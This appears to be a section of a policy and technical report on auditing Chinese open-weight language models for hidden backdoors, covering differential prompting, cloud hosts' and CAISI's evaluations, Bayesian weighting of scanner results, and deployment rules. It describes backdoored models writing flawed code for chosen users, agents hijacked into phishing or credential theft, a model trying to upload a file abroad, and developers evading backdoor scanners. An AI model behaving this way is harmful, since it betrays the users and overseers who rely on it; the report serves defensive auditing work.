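The auditor should also count flaws by type. Suppose a model writes 100 flaws for harmless customers and 119 for the suspected target in the same number of programs, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. If each type of flaw rose by about a fifth, the model would probably just be writing slightly worse code. But if one type rose from 5 to 24 and the others stayed the same, chance would produce such a change only about once in 2,000 tests, which would still be significant after correcting for 20 types of flaw.

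An increase concentrated in one type of flaw would still need a closer look, because training data about government software might contain one particular bad habit. Details of the flaw could help to show whether it was planted. Passwords left in code by accident should vary from program to program, whereas the same password in hundreds of programs would be useful to anyone who knew it. An attacker could avoid this pattern by rotating among common flaws, but would then not know in advance which one a given victim has.

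Someone other than the original team should then score the programs again, using a different method and without knowing which customer each program was for. This requires the original team to publish the programs, the prompts and the number of runs per condition, which Booz Allen has not done. The AI judge or human reviewers should score a random sample from every group, because an error rate measured on the whole collection can hide a bias against one customer's code. If two independent methods find the same type of flaw concentrated in the same customer's programs, scoring errors are an unlikely explanation.

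## Tests by cloud hosts and government evaluators before use

Many organizations that use a large Chinese model rent it from a cloud company, because running it takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek-R1, for example, can need eight Nvidia H200 processors (Nardini and Bhagwat, 2025, *Build with more flexibility*, Google Cloud). The cloud company has the weights and enough computing power to apply most white-box methods before any customer sends a request. Government evaluators could do the same before an agency adopts a model. Both have tested Chinese models, but mostly for things other than hidden conditional behavior.

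### What Microsoft disclosed about DeepSeek-R1

Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to its Azure AI Foundry catalog and to GitHub at the end of January 2025. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, notes that this was only a few days after DeepSeek released the model. Microsoft stated in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated assessments of its behavior and extensive security reviews.

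The announcement does not include the number of prompts, the behaviors Microsoft tested, or the results. Without the number of prompts, a customer cannot calculate even an upper bound on how often the model fails on ordinary requests.

Microsoft has been more specific about the scans it runs on its most visible models before release:

- a search for malicious code embedded in the model
- a search for known and previously unknown software vulnerabilities that target AI models
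- "backdoor detection", a search for signs of supply-chain attacks such as arbitrary code execution and network calls
- an integrity check of the model's layers, components and tensors for tampering or corruption

On this list, "backdoor" means software that does something malicious on the host's machine. A trigger learned in training works without such software. Microsoft made the same distinction in February 2026, when it introduced its scanner for learned triggers. It recommended malware scanning for code hidden in model files and described poisoned weights as a subtler problem, because the model executes no malicious code.

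The integrity check could expose a copy that someone altered after DeepSeek published the original. It would probably not help if DeepSeek had planted a backdoor itself, because the original files would already contain it.

Microsoft also says that teams of experts examine high-profile models, such as DeepSeek-R1, in detail. Customers cannot tell from these descriptions whether anyone searched for a trigger phrase, varied the user's identity or compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from.

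Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) described a flurry of critical security reports by outsiders in the week of the listing. According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, R1 failed to block any harmful prompt in tests by the networking company Cisco. PointGuard AI, which sells security testing, tested the Azure copy with and without Microsoft's content filters. Its *Azure guardrails for DeepSeek R1* reports that the filters helped somewhat but still judges the model unsuitable for business use. Such filters screen for harmful text, so they would be unlikely to stop a model from leaving out a security check in a program.

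### The altered model

On May 8, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee that the company had changed DeepSeek's model. Senator Jacky Rosen had asked him how to approach AI from adversarial countries. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Smith replied that Microsoft does not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, partly because the app sends data to China. He said that because the model itself was open, Microsoft was able to "go in it, analyze it and change the code in the model" and remove its harmful side effects.

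Smith did not say what the side effects were, how Microsoft removed them or whether the copy in its catalog was the altered one. Dataconomy's *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft blocked DeepSeek app for employees* (2025) also noted the lack of detail. Smith probably used "code" loosely, since a model's behavior comes from its weights, which a company usually changes through further training.

Microsoft published one altered version, MAI-DS-R1, though Smith did not name it. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1-FP8* says the company first used the new training data in March 2025, so this cannot be the model it listed in January. According to OpenRouter's *Model Comparison*, the data consisted of 110,000 examples from a public collection and 350,000 multilingual safety examples that Microsoft prepared. Microsoft says it retrained the model to reduce restrictions aligned with the Chinese Communist Party and to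 protect better against harmful content.

Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced Microsoft's retrained version of R1, report that it responded to 99.3 percent of prompts on topics that R1 blocked. This was 2.2 times R1's rate, which must therefore have been about 45 percent. The retrained model also cut harmful content by at least half in both its reasoning and its final answers.

The figures are useful because Microsoft knew which topics to test. They are not evidence that retraining would remove an unknown trigger, since the sleeper-agent backdoors survived broadly similar retraining.

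### Amazon and Google

Amazon made DeepSeek's R1 available through its Bedrock service on January 30, 2025, and offered a fully managed version in March. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* reports no tests by Amazon. It attributes the description of R1's abilities to DeepSeek and advises customers to check the output for bias and monitor results. Amazon recommends its own evaluation tools and Guardrails, a set of configurable filters.

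Customers are better placed than Amazon to test R1 on their own tasks, but they cannot examine the weights of the managed version. If Amazon does not examine them either, nobody is checking that version with white-box methods.

Google's main disclosed precaution is blocking outbound internet access from R1's endpoint, the address to which customers send requests. Nardini and Bhagwat reported this restriction when they announced R1 on Google's service in July 2025, but they did not describe any safety testing before release.

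This restriction should stop Google's server from sending customers' data elsewhere, but a customer's agent usually runs its tool calls on the customer's own machines. If a backdoored model generated a tool call to upload data, Google's server would only return the call as text, and the upload would happen only if the customer's harness ran it. The customer would need to restrict the agent's network access separately.

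The hosts' more recent descriptions are similar. AWS was still directing users of DeepSeek models to Guardrails in August 2026. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft listed malware scanning as the service it offers for highly visible models in its catalog. Microsoft could run its trigger scanner on each new Chinese release and publish the result, which would give customers more information than the phrase "security scanning."

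### One model name, two behaviors

A model can behave differently on two services that offer it under the same name. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service with the version on Amazon Bedrock. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions in 10 categories on subjects sensitive in China, and collected 800 answers from the two versions and six other models.

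They had no agreed standard of a correct answer, so they measured how far each model's answers were from those of the rest. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question *q* and model *M*, the distance was

δ(*q*, *M*) = (1/(*K* − 1)) × Σ cos-dist(answer of *M*, answer of another model)

where *K* is the number of models, here eight, and cos-dist is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The final score is the average over all questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also had AI judges rate each answer on scales running from factual to censored. On the 10-point scale, they measured how much higher a model's typical rating was than those of the others.

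| Model | Distance on China questions | Distance on US questions | GPT-5.2 judge's excess rating on China questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | 0.0296 | 6.0 |
| R1 on Amazon Bedrock | 0.0286 | 0.0274 | −0.5 |
| Six other models | 0.0259 to 0.0287 | 0.0248 to 0.0330 | −0.5 |

On DeepSeek's service, R1's answers differed from the other models' about twice as much as any other model's did. On Amazon's service, its answers were indistinguishable from the group's. The two versions gave similar answers to 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, so the gap was specific to questions about China. The statistical tests led to the same conclusions with four different ways of turning answers into numbers and with two AI judges.

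The same thing happened with Meta, an American company. Its chatbot diverged from the other models on 50 questions about Meta, while the open-weight Llama 4 model did not.

These results do not settle whether the censorship is in R1's weights. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used DeepSeek's online service rather than the published weights, so a filter or hidden instructions there could have produced the difference. Other evidence indicates that the weights contain some censorship. CrowdStrike ran them without outside filters and still saw frequent refusals to write code for Falun Gong, and Microsoft's figures imply that R1 failed to respond properly to more than half of the blocked-topic prompts. Amazon's version may have seemed normal because the 100 questions were milder, or because Amazon serves the model differently.

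The two services may format prompts differently. Amazon's sample code starts R1's turn by opening its reasoning section. Having to reason first might lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined immediately. Testing the downloaded weights with several prompt formats, alongside both services, would show how much of the gap comes from the weights.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their comparison models were Western and that a different group could change the results. Their method is meant to confirm a suspicion about a chosen subject, so it would not find a trigger that nobody thought to include. Its distance measure also flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot on the US questions, although the judges found nothing unusual in either.

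### Checking that the audited copy is the deployed one

An auditor who tested only Amazon's R1 with these questions would have reached the wrong conclusion about DeepSeek's service. An agency could also rely on a clean test of the original weights and then deploy a compressed or retrained version that someone else had tampered with.

Anyone who has the model files can easily check that the weights are the ones an auditor tested. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes it. The auditor can publish the hash of every file tested, and the host can compare them when it loads the model. If the host compresses or retrains the model, the hashes will no longer match and the auditor has to test the new version.

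Copies of a model with matching hashes can still behave differently, because the system prompt, chat format, filters and available tools also affect what the model does. JFrog's backdoored agent often did nothing malicious when the tool-call format was unfamiliar. The serving software can also have faults. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a September 2025 fault in how the service handled a particular request header. It affected hosted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google had to repair the service rather than the models.

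Customers of a hosted service usually cannot see the model files. They can send a fixed set of prompts with randomness turned off and compare the answers, or the token probabilities if the host provides them, with those from a verified copy. Small numerical differences between machines can change some answers, so customers need to measure how often two unmodified copies disagree.

A benchmark score is a much weaker check. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model itself and reproduced the developer's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out errors in its setup. This is good practice, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score of 90 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models in the SilentCall study averaged within about half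 a point of the original over 18 benchmarks, so they would easily have passed such a check.

### What the US government has tested

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence. Hidden triggers would fit that assignment, but none of the four published summaries lists a test for them:

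| Model and publication date | Capability | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks | Censorship | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | None listed | None listed | In four languages | None listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes, and cost | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
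| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyberattacks only | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The broadest study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the hijacking tests, evaluators used malicious instructions to try to divert an agent from its task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

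Hijacking and backdoors can cause the same harm, but they are different weaknesses. Hijacking relies on instructions that any reader would recognize as such, and any attacker can use the method. A backdoor's trigger can be a date or a harmless phrase that works only for those who know it. An attacker has less reason to plant a backdoor in a model that is easy to hijack, but making the model harder to hijack would not necessarily remove an existing trigger.

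The evaluators also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the study showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", so it also had a political purpose. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford objects that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. His objection is a fair reply to anyone who cites the report as proof of a backdoor, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek's models have none, because the report's summary does not mention a search for one.

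NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closest to testing conditional behavior. It was in effect a small differential-prompting test that varied the language of the prompt. The model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese, 7 percent in English and less often still in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored. Evaluators could use the same design to vary the date, the user's employer or the available tools, and measure the effect on code quality or tool calls.

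By 2026 the published tests were narrower. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost. The evaluators chose nine benchmarks in advance, including two that were not public. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. Secret test questions are harder for a developer to train on, which is a good reason to keep some prompts secret in a trigger audit too. Booz Allen tested V4 Pro and other models that month for conditional flaws in code, which CAISI's evaluation did not cover.

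CAISI tested Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute, the only non-US government body involved in these four evaluations. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities and completed one of ten attempts to take over a simulated company network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These tests measure what the model can do when a user asks it to attack something, whereas a backdoor audit tests whether it would act against a user who made no such request.

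The two institutes published the Kimi K3 results on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only some tests because of how the model was hosted. Anyone who later downloaded the weights would therefore need to check that they matched the version the institutes had tested.

Outside the United States, CERT-AGID planted a backdoor and the UK institute ran a sandbagging game. Neither exercise searched for a hidden trigger in a model as released by a Chinese developer.

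### Reviews by security firms

Private forensic reviews have also mostly examined software and model structure rather than searched for backdoors. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, analyzed a smaller model that DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen2 and trained on R1's outputs. Microsoft planned to bring this version to its Copilot+ PCs. HiddenLayer's *Deepsht exposing the security risks of DeepSeek R1* compares the model's computational graph, the map of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, with those of models such as Llama and Mistral. The repeated patterns were very similar.

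An auditor would want to know about an unexplained extra circuit, such as the signature check in the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed. But fine-tuning a backdoor into a model changes the weights and usually not the operations, so a model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor would have the same graph as a clean copy. The result also applies to the smaller model, which uses Alibaba's architecture, and not to the 671-billion-parameter R1.

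Other companies have drawn conclusions that the review doesn't support. Datasaur's *Chinese Open-Weights Models* (2026) claims that HiddenLayer's forensic review found no country-specific backdoors and confirmed that companies can use DeepSeek and Qwen models without added risk from their origin. HiddenLayer, however, wrote in a follow-up post that its first post had raised security concerns and urged caution about deploying R1. Datasaur sells a service for comparing and deploying open-weight models, so it benefits from reassuring customers.

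Protect AI, another security company, analyzed R1 with its commercial products and works with Hugging Face to scan models hosted there. Scanning an entire repository is useful because anyone can upload a modified copy of a popular model with malware in its files, but it does not show whether the weights contain a learned trigger.

### What passing a red-team test is worth

Red-teaming for harmful content can expose a backdoor if a tester uses the trigger by accident, which is more likely when the trigger is a topic such as weapons or hacking. The model may also react to something that only resembles the trigger, as the sleeper-agent models did before adversarial training. That training stopped the models from reacting to similar inputs but did not remove the backdoor, so a developer's own red-teaming can make a backdoor harder for the next tester to find.

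The testers send dangerous requests and count how many the model refuses. Most backdoors would not affect this count. A model can write flawed code for one customer, or upload a file on a certain date, and still refuse every dangerous request.

A rough calculation shows how little a pass changes. Suppose 1 percent of models have a backdoor, 95 percent of clean models pass the red-team test, and 90 percent of backdoored models pass. The chance that a model with a pass has a backdoor is

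0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0095

The test has lowered the probability that the model has a backdoor from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. Microsoft's scanner missed 12 percent of the backdoored models that Microsoft made to test it. If a test had that miss rate and passed 95 percent of clean models, a pass would lower the probability to about 0.13 percent, but only for backdoors like the ones Microsoft planted.

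Failing a red-team test is not much evidence of a backdoor, since weak safety training is a simpler explanation. Weak safety training can also hide a backdoor. If the payload is to comply with harmful requests, an auditor can detect it only when the model switches from refusing to complying, and DeepSeek's R1 refused so rarely in Cisco's test that such a switch would be hard to see. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model* (2025), senators complained that R1 produced harmful content at higher rates than American models and had probably not had thorough safety testing. Stronger safety training would address that complaint but would not show whether the model has hidden triggers.

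Hosts could learn more from their existing red-teaming by repeating it under different conditions. For example, a host could send the same 200 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half ordinary coding tasks, under 20 combinations of date, employer, language and available tools, then compare the 4,000 answers. This might catch the kind of topic-dependent behavior that CrowdStrike reported in R1 on November 20, 2025, almost ten months after Microsoft and Amazon began offering the model. It would not find a secret trigger phrase.

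## Deciding whether to deploy after an inconclusive audit

Many audits of foreign models will end without a clear answer. The auditor may find nothing, or may find something like the uneven code quality in Qwen3-Coder, which could come from a backdoor, political training or chance. The organization that ordered the audit still has to decide whether to use the model, and for what.

### What a clean scan is worth

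Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a backdoor after a test, based on the probability before the test and the test's error rates. This example uses three assumptions:

- One percent of the models under consideration have a backdoor. Nobody has measured this share, and the public record contains no confirmed backdoor in a major Chinese model, so the figure is a placeholder.
- The scanner flags 88 percent of backdoored models. Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41, all with the same backdoor.
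- The scanner never flags a clean model. Microsoft's flagged none of 13.

Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor. The scanner would flag 88 of those and miss 12, and it would pass all 9,900 clean models. A model that passed would therefore have a 12 in 9,912 chance of having a backdoor, or about 0.12 percent. In general, for a prior probability *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

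P(backdoor | pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

This is an eightfold reduction, but only for a developer who did nothing to evade the scanner. Suppose a developer who prepared for the scanner could cut the detection rate to 10 percent, which is a guess. The scanner would then miss 90 of the 100 backdoored models, and a pass would lower the probability only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. An auditor who thought there was an even chance that the developer had prepared would use the average detection rate, 49 percent, and get about 0.5 percent. How much a clean scan lowers the probability therefore depends heavily on how likely the auditor thinks it is that the developer prepared, and the scan provides no evidence about that.

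An alarm is also hard to interpret. If the true false-alarm rate were 21 percent, about the highest consistent with Microsoft's tests on 13 clean models, the scanner would flag 2,079 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones. An alarm would then raise the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to only about 4 percent. Unlike a pass, though, an alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which the auditor can test on the suspect model and on others.

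The starting probability matters as much as the scanner:

| Assumed share of models with a backdoor | After a pass, 88% detection | After a pass, 10% detection | After an alarm, 88% detection and 21% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 9.1% | 32% |

A second scanner with the same detection rate would lower the 0.12 percent to about 0.015 percent if its misses were unrelated to those of the first. The misses are probably related, because methods that look for similar traces tend to miss the same backdoors.

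### When the result would change the decision

Suppose using the model saves an amount *B*, and a backdoor would cost *L* on average, allowing for the chance that its trigger never appears. The model is worth using if the probability that it has a backdoor is below *B*/*L*, the break-even probability.

Suppose a company uses a cheap model to sort customer emails and would lose 20 times its savings if the model had a backdoor. Its break-even probability is 5 percent, which is above every figure in the 1 percent row of the table. The company would use the model whatever the audit found, though it should still test any string the scanner flagged.

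An agency writing software for weapons might lose 10,000 times what it saves. Its break-even probability is 0.01 percent, and even after the more favorable pass, the risk is 12 times that.

The scan matters most between these extremes. A hospital software maker that would lose 500 times its savings has a break-even probability of 0.2 percent. A pass would justify deployment if the scanner finds 88 percent of backdoors, but not if it finds 10 percent. These ratios are invented, and a real organization could only estimate its own. Making that estimate before paying for an audit would still show whether any likely result could change its decision.

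### What each precaution protects against

Refusing to use the model removes any risk from its weights, including triggers that no test would find. The main drawback is the price of the alternative. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that congressional investigators found American models accessed online can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The investigators did not calculate the cost of running open-weight models privately. Companies may also lose the freedom to adapt the model, which Airbnb mentioned as an advantage of open weights.

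A ban based on nationality would also miss many possible attackers. Matsuoka points out that anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model can add a backdoor, and he does not treat a model's national origin as evidence of one. A company that replaced an official Chinese release with a stranger's modified copy of an American model might increase its risk.

Using the model only for low-stakes work keeps some of the savings and limits the damage a hidden behavior could do. The stakes depend more on what the model can access than on how trivial the task looks. Sorting emails is not low-stakes if the model can read the whole customer database. Low-stakes work can also become important later. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives the example of code that is written for a startup and ends up with a defense contractor.

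Isolation and limited tool rights protect against theft and destruction, whether the cause is a backdoor or an attack on a clean model. Matsuoka also recommends protecting the means of recovery. An agent that can alter the backups could destroy them, and restoring a backup could bring back a malicious instruction stored in the agent's memory.

The food delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files against their hashes and accepts only secure file formats. These precautions make agents less useful, for example when a coding agent cannot download software packages, and someone has to manage the exceptions. Isolation also does not protect users from flawed code, because they take the code out of the sandbox themselves.

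Reviewing generated code covers that gap. If reviewers caught 80 percent of insecure programs, then at the rates in CrowdStrike's Tibet comparison, a model that writes 27 insecure programs in 100 would leave about 5 after review, and one that writes 19 would leave about 4. Both figures are far lower than the 19 left by using the second model's code without review. But reviewers would probably catch fewer flaws that an attacker had designed to look like ordinary code. Review also costs more as the amount of code grows, so thorough review could use up the savings from a cheap model. It makes sense to start with code that handles logins, payments and access rights.

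Retraining before use can remove known behavior, such as R1's political restrictions, but it is a poor response to an inconclusive audit because an unknown backdoor could survive it unnoticed. Retraining could also introduce a backdoor if the training data comes from an untrustworthy source. An organization that plans to retrain should therefore audit the model afterwards.

Continued monitoring can catch triggers that nobody thought to test. It requires people who can investigate alarms, and it has to hold suspicious actions for approval rather than only log them, because an upload cannot be undone. The organization also needs to be able to stop using the model. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that replacing an embedded model can take months. Keeping a backup model that has been tested on the same tasks would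 shorten that time, at some extra cost.

These precautions can settle a decision that a scan leaves open. If isolation and code review cut the hospital-software maker's expected loss by 90 percent, the loss would fall from 500 to 50 times its savings and the break-even probability would rise to 2 percent. That is above both 0.12 and 0.9 percent, so the company could decide without knowing whether the developer had prepared for the scan. Even if the precautions used up half the savings, the break-even probability would be 1 percent, still above both.

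### Bans, standards and labels

Booz Allen's proposed ban on untrusted models in government and critical infrastructure makes sense for users like the weapons agency, whose potential losses are so large that no available test could reassure them. It is harder to justify across the whole government, because a backdoor could do little harm in many offices.

The two House committees reached a similar position in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organizations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also recommended evaluating Chinese models systematically. But the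 proposed ban covers Chinese models as a category, so a good evaluation result would apparently not exempt a model.

The committees argue that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and objects that any AI system could have security problems that are hard to detect. He is right that the limits of testing apply to models from every country. The committees would need to argue that Chinese developers are more likely to plant a backdoor, perhaps because their government can compel them to. If they were ten times as likely as others, a Chinese model that passed a scan would still be more likely to have a backdoor than an untested model from elsewhere. For example, if the starting probabilities were 10 percent and 1 percent, a pass at the higher detection rate would lower the Chinese model's probability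 to 1.3 percent.

Just Security's article proposes standards that every model would have to meet, whether American or foreign, open or closed. The standards would cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking, malicious instructions hidden in content the model reads, backdoors, and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The article argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and that no ban can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards.

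NIST could write such standards but not make them binding. The article predicts that cloud companies and large buyers would adopt them first and that government contracts would require them later. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defense contracts in this way. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing program, including regular tests of Chinese models.

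The weakest part of the proposal is its claim that evaluators can measure backdoors the same way as the other problems. They can count how often a model obeys a jailbreak because they can see each response, but for backdoors they can measure only whether a particular method finds one. A public standard would also show developers which tests to prepare for, which could make a pass little stronger as evidence than it is in the 10 percent column. Keeping some of the tests secret, as CAISI has done, would reduce this problem. Even then, a pass would mean only that these methods found no backdoor, whereas the proposal would treat any model that passed as safe.

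Drecksler reports that two other experts who spoke to Rest of World prefer measures short of a ban. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that developers can train the censorship out of a model after its release and that companies can label products built on Chinese models. Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, suggested that every country rate models by appropriate use, as is done with films.

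The retraining that Fedasiuk proposes would not necessarily remove a secret trigger. Just Security's article goes too far in calling labels meaningless without public evaluations to put them in context. If someone discovered a trigger in a popular model, customers could use the labels to see whether they might be affected, and could block it. Without labels they might not know, since companies build their own products on other developers' models. The coding platform Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

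The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Straits Times article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule would be meant to discourage use without imposing new restrictions. When the article was published, it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support.

### Rules in force in late 2026

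The most detailed public rule in the United States covers only DeepSeek. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the company's products and stop buying them. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, which would appear to include Microsoft's retrained version of R1.

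DHS made the order public in October. Contractors for civilian agencies may now have to check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in their government work, and report any use within three business days of finding it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

DHS gave several reasons for the order. DeepSeek stores data in China, whose government has broad legal powers to obtain it. Researchers had also found serious vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app, and DHS warned that the models themselves might contain malware. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds that the department cited "forensic analyses" of security and privacy flaws. Most of these concerns involve DeepSeek's own app and online service. An agency running the weights on its own computers would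 not have to send data to China, but the order appears to ban this too.

An agency can ask for an exception. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists what the request must contain, including the reason, such as a mission-critical need, and the steps the agency would take to reduce the risk. The list does not include a test of the model, though an agency could presumably submit one to support its case. DHS also encouraged agencies to monitor network traffic and improve their logs until they had removed DeepSeek's products.

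The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), neither order gives reasons, and the civilian order is broader because it also covers products developed using DeepSeek's technology.

Governments elsewhere have also restricted DeepSeek by name. Belgium banned it from federal government services in September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted circular banning the use of DeepSeek* describes the ban as a preventative measure against the risks of sending data to DeepSeek's system. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025, also over data concerns, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal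 civilian agencies* (2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the American order, according to the same article.

As described, none of these rules lets an agency keep a model because it passed an audit, or requires an audit of the models it does not restrict. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that DeepSeek's is the only Chinese AI model the DHS order names. The order therefore does not cover Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which tried to upload a file to Beijing in Cohere's test.

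### Decisions that depend on the audit

Some companies' deployment decisions have little to do with testing. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A clean audit would not remove that risk. Isolating an agent is worthwhile whatever an audit finds, because an agent with no hidden behavior can still be hijacked or make mistakes.

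An audit can help an organization choose how to use a model. If the auditor confirms a trigger, the organization can reject the model or block the trigger. If differential prompting shows that the model writes worse code when the prompt names the organization, the organization can remove its name from prompts and files, or use another model for that work. Results broken down by type of flaw, if reliable, would also help reviewers decide where to look first.

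Customers who rent a model may have to commission these tests themselves. Just Security reports that in its current documentation, Microsoft says it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, and leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer. This is a much weaker assurance than Microsoft's original claim to have tested DeepSeek-R1.

Future American restrictions on private use could also depend on test results. The Commerce Department has a program for restricting foreign technology that poses a security risk. In June 2024 it used the program to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. The ban did not depend on the quality of the software. In January 2025 the department instead restricted a whole category of technology, the connected-vehicle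 systems supplied by companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Just Security's article suggests taking the category approach with AI models and using test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.
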